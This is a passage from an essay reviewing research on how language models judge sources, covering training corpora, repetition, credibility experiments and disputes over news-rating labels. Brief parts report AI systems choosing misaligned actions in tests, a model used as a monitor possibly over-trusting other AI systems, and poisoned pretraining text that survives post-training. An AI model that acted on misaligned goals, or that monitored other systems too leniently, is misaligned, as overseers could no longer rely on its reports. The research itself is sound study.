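The selection of texts is another problem. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of Luo and colleagues' corpus, so the model mostly reflects people who published books that a university chose to keep. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, adds that a model of a period's texts may not capture how the people who wrote them thought.

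A cut-off date also doesn't always keep out later material. Luo and colleagues note that talkie can name the US president in 1936, after its cut-off, and that post-training with modern AI feedback brings in modern habits. To avoid those habits, they built their own model's example answers from the wording of documents written before 1913.

Historical models suggest one limit on small changes to the mix. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned a modern model on period prose. Its output fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still distinguish it from real historical text, and the researchers tentatively concluded that simulating a past outlook may require pretraining on period text. Late additions were enough in the test by Tice and colleagues, which had only two options and an obvious right answer, but changing how a model writes and reasons about everything may take much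 more.

### Repetition is not corroboration

Changing the mix of sources affects a model's answers by changing how many documents support each one. As in the forum example, a model that matches its corpus gives answer B over answer A odds equal to the number of documents supporting B divided by the number supporting A. A careful reader who starts undecided would instead count independent witnesses, multiplying the odds of B by the likelihood ratio for each witness who supports B and dividing by it for each who supports A.

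The two rules give very different answers. Take ten documents for A, twenty for B, and witnesses with a likelihood ratio of 4.

| Witnesses behind the documents | Odds of B for a careful reader | Odds of B for a model that matches its corpus |
|---|---|---|
| All thirty are independent | About 1,000,000 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| One witness for each answer, and the rest are copies | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Ten witnesses for A, but only one for B, whom nineteen others copied | About 1 to 260,000 | 2 to 1 |

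Training overweights copies and underweights independent agreement. Giving B's source a different weight would change the 2 in the last column, but all three rows would still have the same number. To do better, a developer needs to know which documents depend on each other.

This is feasible when copies share wording. Waight and colleagues found copies by comparing five-word sequences. A developer could do the same, then divide the weight of each group of copies by the number of documents in it, so that a script printed in a thousand newspapers would count once. In the third row, this would leave A with ten documents and B with one, which at least favors the right answer. The method would miss a rumour that people retell in their own words.

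Weighting can reflect some of the other criteria for judging testimony. A developer could give more weight to sources that have a good track record, were close to the events, or have nothing to gain. But a single weight per source can't represent that a newspaper is good on elections and poor on nutrition, and no weight on a source can represent how well a particular claim fits other evidence.

Without deliberate weighting, a web corpus may even reverse the criterion of interest by including more text from the publishers with the strongest motive to persuade. Waight and colleagues observe that state media often leave their articles free to read, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers or sue AI companies for using their work.

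The synthetic documents of Tice and colleagues are not at all independent, because six language models wrote all 14.9 million of them from the same few thousand scenarios. Even six would be too high a count of independent sources, since the models wrote about good or bad conduct as instructed. They would have produced the same text whatever AI systems are really like, so the documents have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about how AI behaves. Training on them still reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

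### Teaching values by example

One could fairly reply that the documents were never meant as evidence. A parent who teaches a child to share by sharing isn't claiming that most people share, and nobody would object that the child has seen only one family do it. Minder and colleagues build on a similar view of language models, in which pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, each with its own values, and the finished assistant inherits traits from them. On that view, the synthetic documents give the model practice in one character. A thousand examples from the same author may be repetitive, but they aren't false evidence that a thousand independent sources agree.

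Some of the evidence from the dispatch job supports this. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that covered five of the charter's seven rules, then tested the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had read the charter documents and 19% if it hadn't. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced examples of dispatchers applying the two rules with the same amount of general description. A smaller model showed the same pattern. Models seem to learn conduct better from examples than from general description, which may also be why the 164 contrary examples had such a large effect.

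The reply seems right about conduct, but a model trained on millions of accounts of AI systems resisting temptation may also learn to expect that AI systems usually resist it. The training can make this true of the model itself, but not of any other system. If a developer then used the model to monitor other AI systems, it might trust them too much. Researchers could check by asking a model trained this way to predict how other AI systems behave, then comparing its predictions with those systems' records.

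The reply doesn't help with state media either. "China is a democratic country" expresses approval but also makes a claim about the world, and a model that repeats it after reading thousands of scripted articles is relying on a single interested source. Much political text mixes fact and value in this way, so a developer can't exempt it from the rules of testimony by calling it moral education.

Teaching by example also works for almost any value. The same method produced charter-following and profit-seeking dispatchers at nearly the same rate, so a developer can't use the number of examples to decide which value to teach.

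## How finished models judge the sources put in front of them

A finished model often has to judge sources within a single prompt, for example when a search tool returns several web pages that disagree. Researchers test this by putting claims from named sources in the prompt and recording which claims the model adopts. The results describe a skill or habit the model has at the end of training, not how it absorbed its training documents. The two can differ. For example, the model that Slocum and colleagues studied recognised warnings in its prompt but not, in effect, during training. None of the tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

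### Institutions, individuals and repetition

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the facts and the sources so that models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of either. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Olmo, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users.

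The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added the sources:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

They averaged this over 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders. Every model favored a table with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, government sources ranked first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users last, and 11 of the 13 models favored both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. Academic titles made little difference, which is reasonable because a doctorate doesn't make someone more likely to know a stranger's date of birth.

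Some of the preference for government sources may reflect the agencies' competence on the topic rather than deference to institutions, because the agencies suited the questions. A civil registry, for example, supplied the facts about people.

The researchers then tested independence by setting one government table against different kinds of support from social media users.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference, in points |
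|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 |
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 |

In the first two cases all 13 models switched to the social media answer, and in the third they kept the government's answer. A historian would do nearly the opposite, giving some weight to a second witness but no extra weight to a witness who repeats himself. Next-token training also overweights copies, but the cause here must be different, because a model's parameters don't change while it reads a prompt.

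Telling the models that repetition should not influence their choice reduced the effect but did not remove it. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model so that, when it saw a table twice, it gave the answer the original model gave after seeing it once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources disagreed, even though the training examples included neither kind of source. This is a rare case of training that directly rewards a model for ignoring copies. However, the copies were exact, so a developer could have deleted them instead.

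The researchers also repeated the main test with a third option, "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave that option a probability below 10% even when neither table had a source and nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

### An unreliable source with nothing to contradict it

Abstaining matters most when the only available source is a bad one. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this case in the first of three tasks in *The SMeL Test*. They used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, in styles ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to the forum 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy theories. They labelled each document with its supposed source and, in the prompt, told the model being tested to ignore sources that weren't clearly trustworthy.

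In the first task, the answer appeared only in an unreliable document among 15 irrelevant web pages, so the model should have said "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from two documents, each containing a different fact, and using the fact from the unreliable one counted as an error. The table gives error rates for unreliable documents in the style of 4chan, with *Britannica* as the reliable source.

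| Model | 4chan alone | 4chan contradicts *Britannica* | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose *Britannica* over 4chan, yet repeated 4chan's figure nearly every time when it had no alternative. It evidently distinguished the two sources but did not treat 4chan as too unreliable to use alone. The third task fits this explanation, because nothing there contradicts the unreliable document's claim either. These models had instructions to abstain, though without them one could defend passing on the only information available, as Reid might have done.

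Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models that reason at length before answering do better on all three tasks. The table supports this for the second task only. On the third, o3 made about twice as many errors as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in this way. Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families did no better overall than smaller ones.

The documents differed in style as well as in their labels, so a model could have recognised 4chan by its language. The researchers partly addressed this with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted contradictory trivial facts, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into each pair. Error rates rose to 43.1% for Llama and 28.8% for GPT-4o. Gemini's error rate was 24.0%, but this included "I don't know" answers, which it gave 22% of the time. It therefore seldom gave the unreliable article's claim as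 its answer. When asked to explain, it typically called the Reuters article more trustworthy but still did not choose between the two.

### Misjudging a source and failing to use the judgement

A model could go wrong because it rates a source's reliability inaccurately, or because it rates it accurately but doesn't use the rating. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, separated these two errors using 132 real news outlets and 13 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model a question with a numerical answer, such as Haiti's ratio of pupils to teachers in 1984. They then told the model that a named outlet had given a figure, either correct or off by a factor of two or three, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, they compared how far each model's answer moved with the outlet's reliability,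 as measured by a score that combines several published ratings.

The correlation was 0.03. The correlation with the outlet's popularity was 0.07, which is still tiny. Both figures may be too low because the researchers measured each change in the question's own units, and a change of a few percentage points isn't comparable with a change of a few billion dollars. But when they compared outlets on the same question with the same size of error, the more reliable outlet produced the larger change only 51 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

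Newer and larger models were better at keeping a correct answer when an outlet contradicted it. GPT-5 kept its correct answer 92% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53%. But newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing between outlets. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model check a claim, while judging an outlet requires specific knowledge about it.

To find the source of the failure, the researchers told the models to rate each outlet before answering again.

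| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's rating and the published score | 0.41 |
| The model's change of answer and its own rating | 0.46 |
| The model's change of answer and the published score | 0.09 |

Both steps fall short of the 1 that a perfect judge would score. Rating first did help, since the correlation of 0.46 is about three times the one without the instruction. But 0.46 may overstate how much the models used their ratings. A model that judges a figure absurd could rate its outlet low and leave its own answer unchanged, without the rating affecting that answer.

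*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models agreed with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on 85 to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard calls unreliable. That figure doesn't count reliable sites that the models wrongly rated unreliable, so a model that called every site unreliable would score 100%. The three models did tend to call right-leaning outlets unreliable when NewsGuard did not. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was stronger than the one the model showed when choosing between tables, and in 38 it was the opposite. A model's stated opinion of a source is therefore a poor predictor of how it will treat the source's claims.

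The models that Schuster and colleagues tested ranked sources consistently, while those that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested barely distinguished them. The difference may lie in the task. A model shown two conflicting tables can choose between them only by their sources, whereas a model shown a single outlet's answer can compare it with its own. The first two SMeL tasks show a similar contrast. But the Schuster and Ashkinaze experiments also differ in their models, measures and sources (broad types in one, individual newspapers in the other), so this explanation needs a direct test.

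### Statistics that cannot be true

A reader can judge a report by whether it makes sense, as well as by its source's reputation. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models check that reports make sense in workplace chats where four sources gave conflicting estimates. They used Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B Think and GPT-5.4. The chat topics included a company's customer retention rate, the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

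In the first chat, an analyst reports that 75% of customers stay, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 78%. In another version the interval is 74.97 to 75.03%. A sample of that size would normally leave a margin of nearly 2 points either way, so 0.03 is impossible. The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

$$\frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ the analyst's figure and $c$ the average of the other three. If the others average 46%, a model that answers 60.5% scores 0.5.

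When all three other sources disagreed with the analyst, describing a suitable method and giving valid statistics raised the analyst's influence by 0.445 on average, compared with a bare claim. Technical jargon that didn't fit the problem added very little, but impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

When asked to review the retention claim on its own, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the chat, five of the models questioned it in their visible reasoning in only 12 to 29% of cases, and in roughly half to three quarters of those they endorsed the analyst anyway. The flaw in the advertising chat takes specialist knowledge to see, and no model found it more than 23% of the time even in isolation, so the models failed there mostly because they couldn't recognize it.

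The average across the three chats also hides Opus's partial success with the retention figure. When Pradhan and Goley asked which source it would rely on most for that figure, Opus named the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics and 52% with impossible ones. In the advertising chat, it named the analyst every time, whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

Pradhan and Goley also tried adding instructions, the most detailed of which was a checklist of the kinds of error to look for. Without the checklist, valid statistics had between 0 and 0.10 more influence than impossible ones, depending on the model. With it, the difference grew in all six models, to between 0.11 and 0.28. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced blanket scepticism, because models that lowered their trust in impossible statistics also lowered it in valid ones. Their figures also allow a more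 favourable reading, in which the checklist made some models too suspicious of good evidence but improved their ability to tell good evidence from bad. Few users could write such a list, since they would have to know what kind of error to expect.

The experiment also tested the effect of conflicts of interest by adding remarks meant to disclose them. These changed the analyst's influence by only 0.018. This is weak evidence that a source's motives don't affect models' judgments, because the remarks were subtle and some didn't disclose a conflict. In the retention chat, the analyst says they built the model when they brought in the company as a possible investment. In one version of the disease chat, the supposed conflict is that the epidemiologist's model had predicted the last surge two weeks early, which is a reason to trust the epidemiologist more. A fair test would state plainly that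 a source gains money if readers believe it.

### How far a good record carries

Goldman thought track record might be the best criterion. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tests it with two invented villagers who forecast a river's level. The prompt lists 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes. One villager was right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than a coin toss. Each then endorses further claims, and the model rates each claim's probability from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher the model rated a claim when the better forecaster endorsed it.

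| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause of an event | Spiritual cause of the same event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Bayes' rule gives a standard for the first column. If a rise and a fall are equally likely beforehand, a forecast from someone who is right 90% of the time should raise the probability of the predicted outcome to 90%, and a forecast from someone who is right half the time should leave it at 50%. The gap between the two should be about 40 points, or slightly less because 20 weeks is a short record. Qwen and Sonnet came close to this, while GPT-5 and Llama used less than half of the available evidence.

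The second column covers claims such as the idea that a summer fever comes from nearby goat pens. Llama looks like the exception, but Fricker might well agree with it, since skill at predicting rivers is little evidence of knowing what causes disease. The other five models may be extending trust too far.

For the third column, the claim might be that burial-ground spirits cause the fever. Most models gave such claims a probability below 8% when nobody endorsed them, so an endorsement had less room to make a difference. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a 5% claim would rise to about 32% if the forecaster were as reliable about spirits as about the river. The researcher also ran a version in which the model plays a lifelong resident of a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting probabilities to between 26% and 63%. The forecaster's better record still added much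 more to natural explanations than to spiritual ones in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 (25 to 27 percentage points against 5 to 9). The gap was smaller in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen.

When the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, his record raised the models' ratings of claims about natural causes by 5 to 18 points less, although his forecasts were just as accurate. Ratings of established scientific statements barely changed, whoever endorsed them, since the models already rated these statements at 77 to 89.

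In a separate study, the same six models judged vague New Age statements attributed to a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found the physicist more credible, but the models favored the spiritual leader in 10 of 12 tests. When the statements used the vocabulary of physics, the models favored the physicist in 10 of 12. The models seem to match speakers to subjects more strictly than people do. But the study used only two statements of each kind, all of them meaningless, so it is hard to tell whether the models were responding to competence or to vocabulary.

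### Which criteria the models apply

The table compares the results with the six criteria for judging testimony.

| Criterion | Without special instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Applied when the prompt lists past results; hardly applied to real news outlets | Slightly better when the model rates the outlet first |
| Competence on the topic | Applied, through the fit between method, role and subject | Not tested separately |
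| Interest | No clear sign of use, but the test was weak | Not tested separately |
| Closeness to the event | Slight preference for newspapers from the same place; eyewitnesses and retellings not compared | Not tested |
| Independence | Neglected, since repetition by one source outweighs a better source | Somewhat better, but often not enough |
| Fit with other evidence | Partly applied to facts the model knows; mostly neglected for statistics inside a report | Better with a list of specific checks |

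The models also respond to popularity and to the type of publisher, which are at best indirect signs of reliability. A site owner can buy followers or choose an official-sounding name much more easily than they can build a record of accurate reporting.

### Pretraining or post-training

Every model in these experiments had been through post-training, so the experiments can't separate its effects from those of pretraining. Either could plausibly explain the results. Ahdritz and Kleiman blame the lack of metadata in pretraining and suggest adding web addresses. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* points out that religious writing often treats mystery as fitting, while scientific writing treats it as a gap to fill, and a model could absorb both attitudes from its corpus. But post-training could also contribute, because developers train assistants to be respectful about faith. Similarly, Pradhan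 and Goley suggest that models may learn from the people who rate their answers to reward the appearance of rigour.

The agreement between models from different companies doesn't settle the matter, because companies use similar web text and similar post-training methods.

Pradhan and Goley come closest to a test by comparing four post-training stages of Olmo 3. They calculated how much more the model was influenced by a suitable method than by unsuitable jargon, and by valid statistics than by impossible ones.

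| Stage | Suitable method over jargon | Valid over impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference data | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, version 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Reinforcement learning appears to have improved the judgement of methods but done little for the judgement of numbers. The weakness with numbers was already there after the first stage, so preference data didn't create it. But that stage is itself part of post-training, and the comparison leaves out the base model, so it can't show whether the weakness came from pretraining.

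Adding the base model would be fairly easy for Olmo, whose developers publish it. Schuster and colleagues' method would also work on the base model, because the method uses the probabilities of two answers and doesn't need a model that can hold a conversation. Even then, a habit that first appeared after post-training could depend on knowledge from pretraining that didn't affect the base model's answers. To find out what source information in pretraining contributes, researchers would have to pretrain two models on the same documents, one with source tags and one without, give them identical post-training, and run these tests on both.

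## When people disagree about which sources are reliable

A program can copy web addresses into pretraining data, so comparing a model trained with them to one trained without them doesn't require anyone to judge sources. But before a site can be given a reliability label, someone has to decide how much to trust it. Organisations that rate news sites have the largest supply of ready-made labels, so a developer would probably start with those.

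### How closely expert ratings match

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 websites. The raters included NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and a group of professional fact-checkers. They used different scales and criteria, but every pair of sets was positively correlated, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.86. The researchers conclude that experts generally agree on which news sites are better than others.

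The raters agree most clearly at the extremes, where the combined score gives Reuters 1.00 and the conspiracy site Infowars 0.05. They differ more about partisan sites, as these examples from the paper show. All scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and Lasser's come from an earlier dataset by one of the researchers.

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
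| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The developer could get a rating of quite good or almost worthless for Common Dreams, a progressive site, depending on whom they ask. Some of the comparisons also cover few sites. The fact-checkers rated only 60, and NewsGuard had rated 44 of those.

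Turning scores into simple labels creates more disagreement. Under NewsGuard's guideline, a site that scores below 0.60 fails to meet basic standards. If a developer applied the same cutoff to every set of ratings, 80% of the fact-checkers' sites would fail but only 29% of Ad Fontes's, partly because the two groups chose different sites to rate.

Missing ratings also cause problems. One of the six sets, the Iffy index, lists only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every unlisted site a 1. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com got a 1 on this measure and a 0 from the fact-checkers. The method does little harm in a comparison of rating sets, but a developer who did the same would label every unexamined site as reliable.

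### Why agreement can mislead

Suppose that each rater's score is the sum of three independent parts: the site's true accuracy, an assumption that all the raters share, and the rater's own error. If $V_T$, $V_S$ and $V_N$ are the variances of these parts, the correlation between any two raters is

$$\frac{V_T + V_S}{V_T + V_S + V_N}$$

Accuracy and the shared assumption enter this formula in the same way, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the agreement comes from each. The table gives three cases in which raters agree equally well.

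| $V_T$ | $V_S$ | $V_N$ | Correlation between two raters | Correlation between the average of six raters and true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Averaging removes most of the raters' individual errors but not the one they share. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all their sources would remain in the combined score.

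News raters share assumptions. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) compares two rating organisations and finds that both took their criteria from principles of good journalism. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) identifies eleven criteria that people use to assess a news site, and NewsGuard's criteria cover seven of them. These criteria are sensible, but several concern an outlet's procedures, such as whether it corrects errors or identifies its advertising. Raters who relied on procedures would agree with one another even if outlets with good procedures were no more accurate than others.

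More recent collections don't test this. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* covers 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries, but it merges existing ratings, so it inherits whatever those raters have in common. An independent test would have people check a sample of claims from many outlets against records, with the outlets' names hidden.

The same caution applies when the raters are language models. To check the KoCo tags, Li and colleagues compared their small tagging model with commercial models, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, on 1,000 documents. Average agreement was 81.8% on the type of source, 82.6% on the type of content and 75.5% on stability. These figures measure agreement between models, which may have learned the same mistakes from similar web text. The tags also describe what kind of document a page is, which is much easier to judge than whether to believe it.

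### Wikipedia's list of sources

Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia maintain a public list of sources whose reliability they have often debated, with a verdict on each and links to the debates. In 2024 they decided that the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, was generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Editors who supported the decision argued that the league's advocacy for Israel affected its factual claims and that the league treated some criticism of Israel as antisemitism. The league called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise the organisation.

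Most of this dispute is about interest, one of the six criteria for judging testimony. The editors thought a committed advocate couldn't be a neutral source on that conflict, while the league and its supporters regarded its long experience tracking antisemitism as competence. Both considerations can apply to the same organisation. The editors limited their verdict by subject and still treated the league as generally reliable on matters such as American hate groups.

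### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard's journalists score news sites on nine criteria of credibility and transparency. The company's *News Reliability Ratings* page lists AI providers among the users of its ratings, so a dispute about the ratings could affect language models as well as advertising.

The conservative Media Research Center contends in published studies that NewsGuard tends to rate liberal outlets higher, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). NewsGuard replies that it applies clearly defined criteria and that Fox News has sometimes scored higher than the former MSNBC.

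In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded NewsGuard's records on its ratings, methods and communications. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the agency was unconstitutionally punishing it for its journalism. NewsGuard says its ratings are apolitical and that no government body should decide what news people consume.

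In April 2026 the FTC accused three large advertising agencies of colluding on a common "brand safety" standard that could cut off advertising to sites carrying "misinformation". The FTC alleges that firms like NewsGuard used the "misinformation" label to promote demonetising disfavored political viewpoints. It also argues that the common standard protected the agencies from competition and deprived advertisers of standards suited to their own needs. The three agencies settled, and a court approved the orders.

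The FTC then dropped its demand for records, saying the settlement had resolved the matter. NewsGuard responded that the settlement made things worse by restricting the agencies' use of ratings like its own unless an advertiser asked for them. A judge refused to block the FTC's actions for now, and appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the alleged harm on October 6, 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

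Each side offers weak evidence about bias. If liberal outlets score higher on average, the raters may be biased, or the liberal outlets in the sample may be more accurate. A few cases in which Fox News scored higher don't rule out a general bias. Checking anonymous claims from both groups of outlets would be much more informative.

The FTC's competition argument applies to AI whether or not NewsGuard is biased. If every developer bought the same labels, every model would learn the same mistakes, and comparing the models' answers would no longer reveal them.

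### Government rules

Some governments set conditions for the sources that developers use. Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, developers of generative AI services should assess each source before collecting text from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal or unhealthy". That category includes terrorist propaganda, obscenity and rumours, but also content that harms the nation's honour and interests. Regulations issued a year earlier require developers to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. These requirements can conflict, because the 5% test could exclude an accurate foreign newspaper that often criticises the Chinese government but would admit one that prints government scripts.

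The executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It doesn't list acceptable sources, but it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. To justify the requirement, the order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, which was a clear factual error. Critics object that a government that decides which views count as ideology will push developers towards its own views.

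Both governments say they want accuracy, and both object to particular political content. A developer who must satisfy either one could easily end up labeling sources "reliable" partly because the government finds them acceptable.

### One score for every subject

A single score per site hides differences between subjects. Take an outlet that is right in 95% of its claims about sport and 60% of its claims about politics. If sport makes up 80% of its output, its overall accuracy is

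$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88$$

A reader who relies on this score will trust the outlet's political claims too much and its sports pages slightly too little. Suppose a political question has two answers that seem equally likely. After the outlet reports one of them, the reader should give that answer a probability of 60%, but using the score, they will give it 88%. If a second, independent outlet with the same record agrees, the probability should be 69%, but the reader will put it at 98%.

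A label with this flaw could be hard for a model to overcome, because models in the experiments with random tags sometimes followed a highly informative tag instead of the evidence.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a site's content is rarely if ever uniform in quality, and that poor sites often reprint accurate Associated Press stories. *TRACE* shows how a site-wide score can end up in training data. Its developers collected text on 21 subjects, including medicine, sport and religion. They gave each source a single starting score, weighted 40% Media Bias/Fact Check, 35% Ad Fontes and 25% NewsGuard, so an outlet's medical reporting began with the same score as its sports reporting.

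### Prestige and politics mistaken for accuracy

Checking accuracy takes a lot of work, so raters often judge sources by something easier to observe. Science Feedback gives the maximum credibility score to all 892 university domains it took from a world ranking of universities. The ranking measures academic excellence, but a university's website also carries press releases and, often, personal pages that nobody has reviewed.

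The automatic quality filters that many developers use to choose pretraining text have a similar weakness. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favors web pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. When they ran it on American high school newspapers, it tended to give higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores also did not track how factually reliable news sources were. A developer who used the scores to judge reliability would be rewarding a style of writing that some students have more opportunity to learn.

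Political associations can have the same effect. They may help explain why the three models in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* tended to rate right-leaning outlets as unreliable when NewsGuard did not. In the paper's first version, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), the models were given the homepages of 2,302 outlets. The words they identified as decisive for unreliable sites included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state", while "local news" counted in a site's favor.

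The comparison treats NewsGuard's ratings as correct. If the Media Research Center is right that NewsGuard favors liberal outlets, the models' ratings favor those outlets even more than the results suggest. The three models are now old, but the method would work equally well on new ones.

### Labels that go out of date

An outlet can change its owner, staff or standards while keeping its name and web address. Wikipedia's editors, for example, regard the technology news site CNET as generally reliable up to October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it, and as generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-prone articles written by AI. They treat the two years in between as a separate period. Labeling all of cnet.com as either reliable or unreliable would be wrong for a large part of its archive.

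NewsGuard regularly updates its ratings as sites change, according to *MurkySky* (2025), which used those ratings to measure the reliability of news on the social network Bluesky. Updates help people who read a site today, but a pretraining corpus can contain twenty years of articles, so a developer needs the rating that applied when each article appeared.

A trained model is harder to correct than a database, because it may be impossible to recover what it learned from each source. A developer who finds out that a label was wrong may have to retrain the model.

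Labels also give people a motive to plant malicious text on trusted sites, because such text, once in a pretraining corpus, can influence a model even after post-training (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*).

### Models that rate sources for later models

No group of people could read billions of web pages, so developers will probably use language models to rate most of them. Later models will then be trained on those ratings, including the mistakes.

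*TRACE* shows how this can go wrong. Most of its text came from reliable sources, so its developers damaged some articles to create examples with lower scores. For each kind of damage, they asked three older models, including GPT-3.5, how much of the original information remained, and multiplied the source's score by the answer. The table applies this rule to an article from a source with a score of 0.9.

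| Damage to the article | Share of information that the models thought remained | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Common words misspelled | 85% | 0.77 |
| Words cut back to their stems | 62% | 0.56 |
| Numbers changed or deleted | 50% | 0.45 |
| Words replaced by their opposites | 40% | 0.36 |

An article with corrupted figures scores only 0.11 less than one with damaged grammar and correct figures. Both scores fall between 0.4 and 0.6, which according to *TRACE*'s user guide means that the content may be partly accurate. *TRACE* acknowledges that recoverable information isn't the same as reliability. But a model trained on these scores learns to penalise clumsy writing almost as heavily as false statistics. Testing the model on more articles scored in the same way can't reveal the error, because those scores have the same flaw.

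Repetition could make such errors worse. Let $b_n$ be the number of points by which the $n$-th model overrates some group of sources. If each model inherits a fraction $\lambda$ of its predecessor's bias and adds $c$ points of its own, then

$$b_{n+1} = \lambda b_n + c$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $c = 2$, the bias climbs towards 10 points, five times what any one model adds. If each model inherited all of the previous model's bias, the bias would grow without limit. These values are invented. Fresh human ratings at each stage would reduce $\lambda$. To measure $\lambda$, researchers would have to train several generations of raters and compare each with ratings that no model had influenced.

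Li and colleagues warn that their tagger could misclassify writing from underrepresented groups. They try to limit this by asking it to describe documents rather than judge their quality. When they replaced the tagger with a much smaller model, the benefit to pretraining was about the same. They take this as evidence that KoCo doesn't work by passing on the tagger's knowledge. It also suggests that the tagger doesn't have to be very capable to produce the benefit. Its mistakes would probably matter more if the labels were meant to show what to believe.

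### Whether models should consider the source at all

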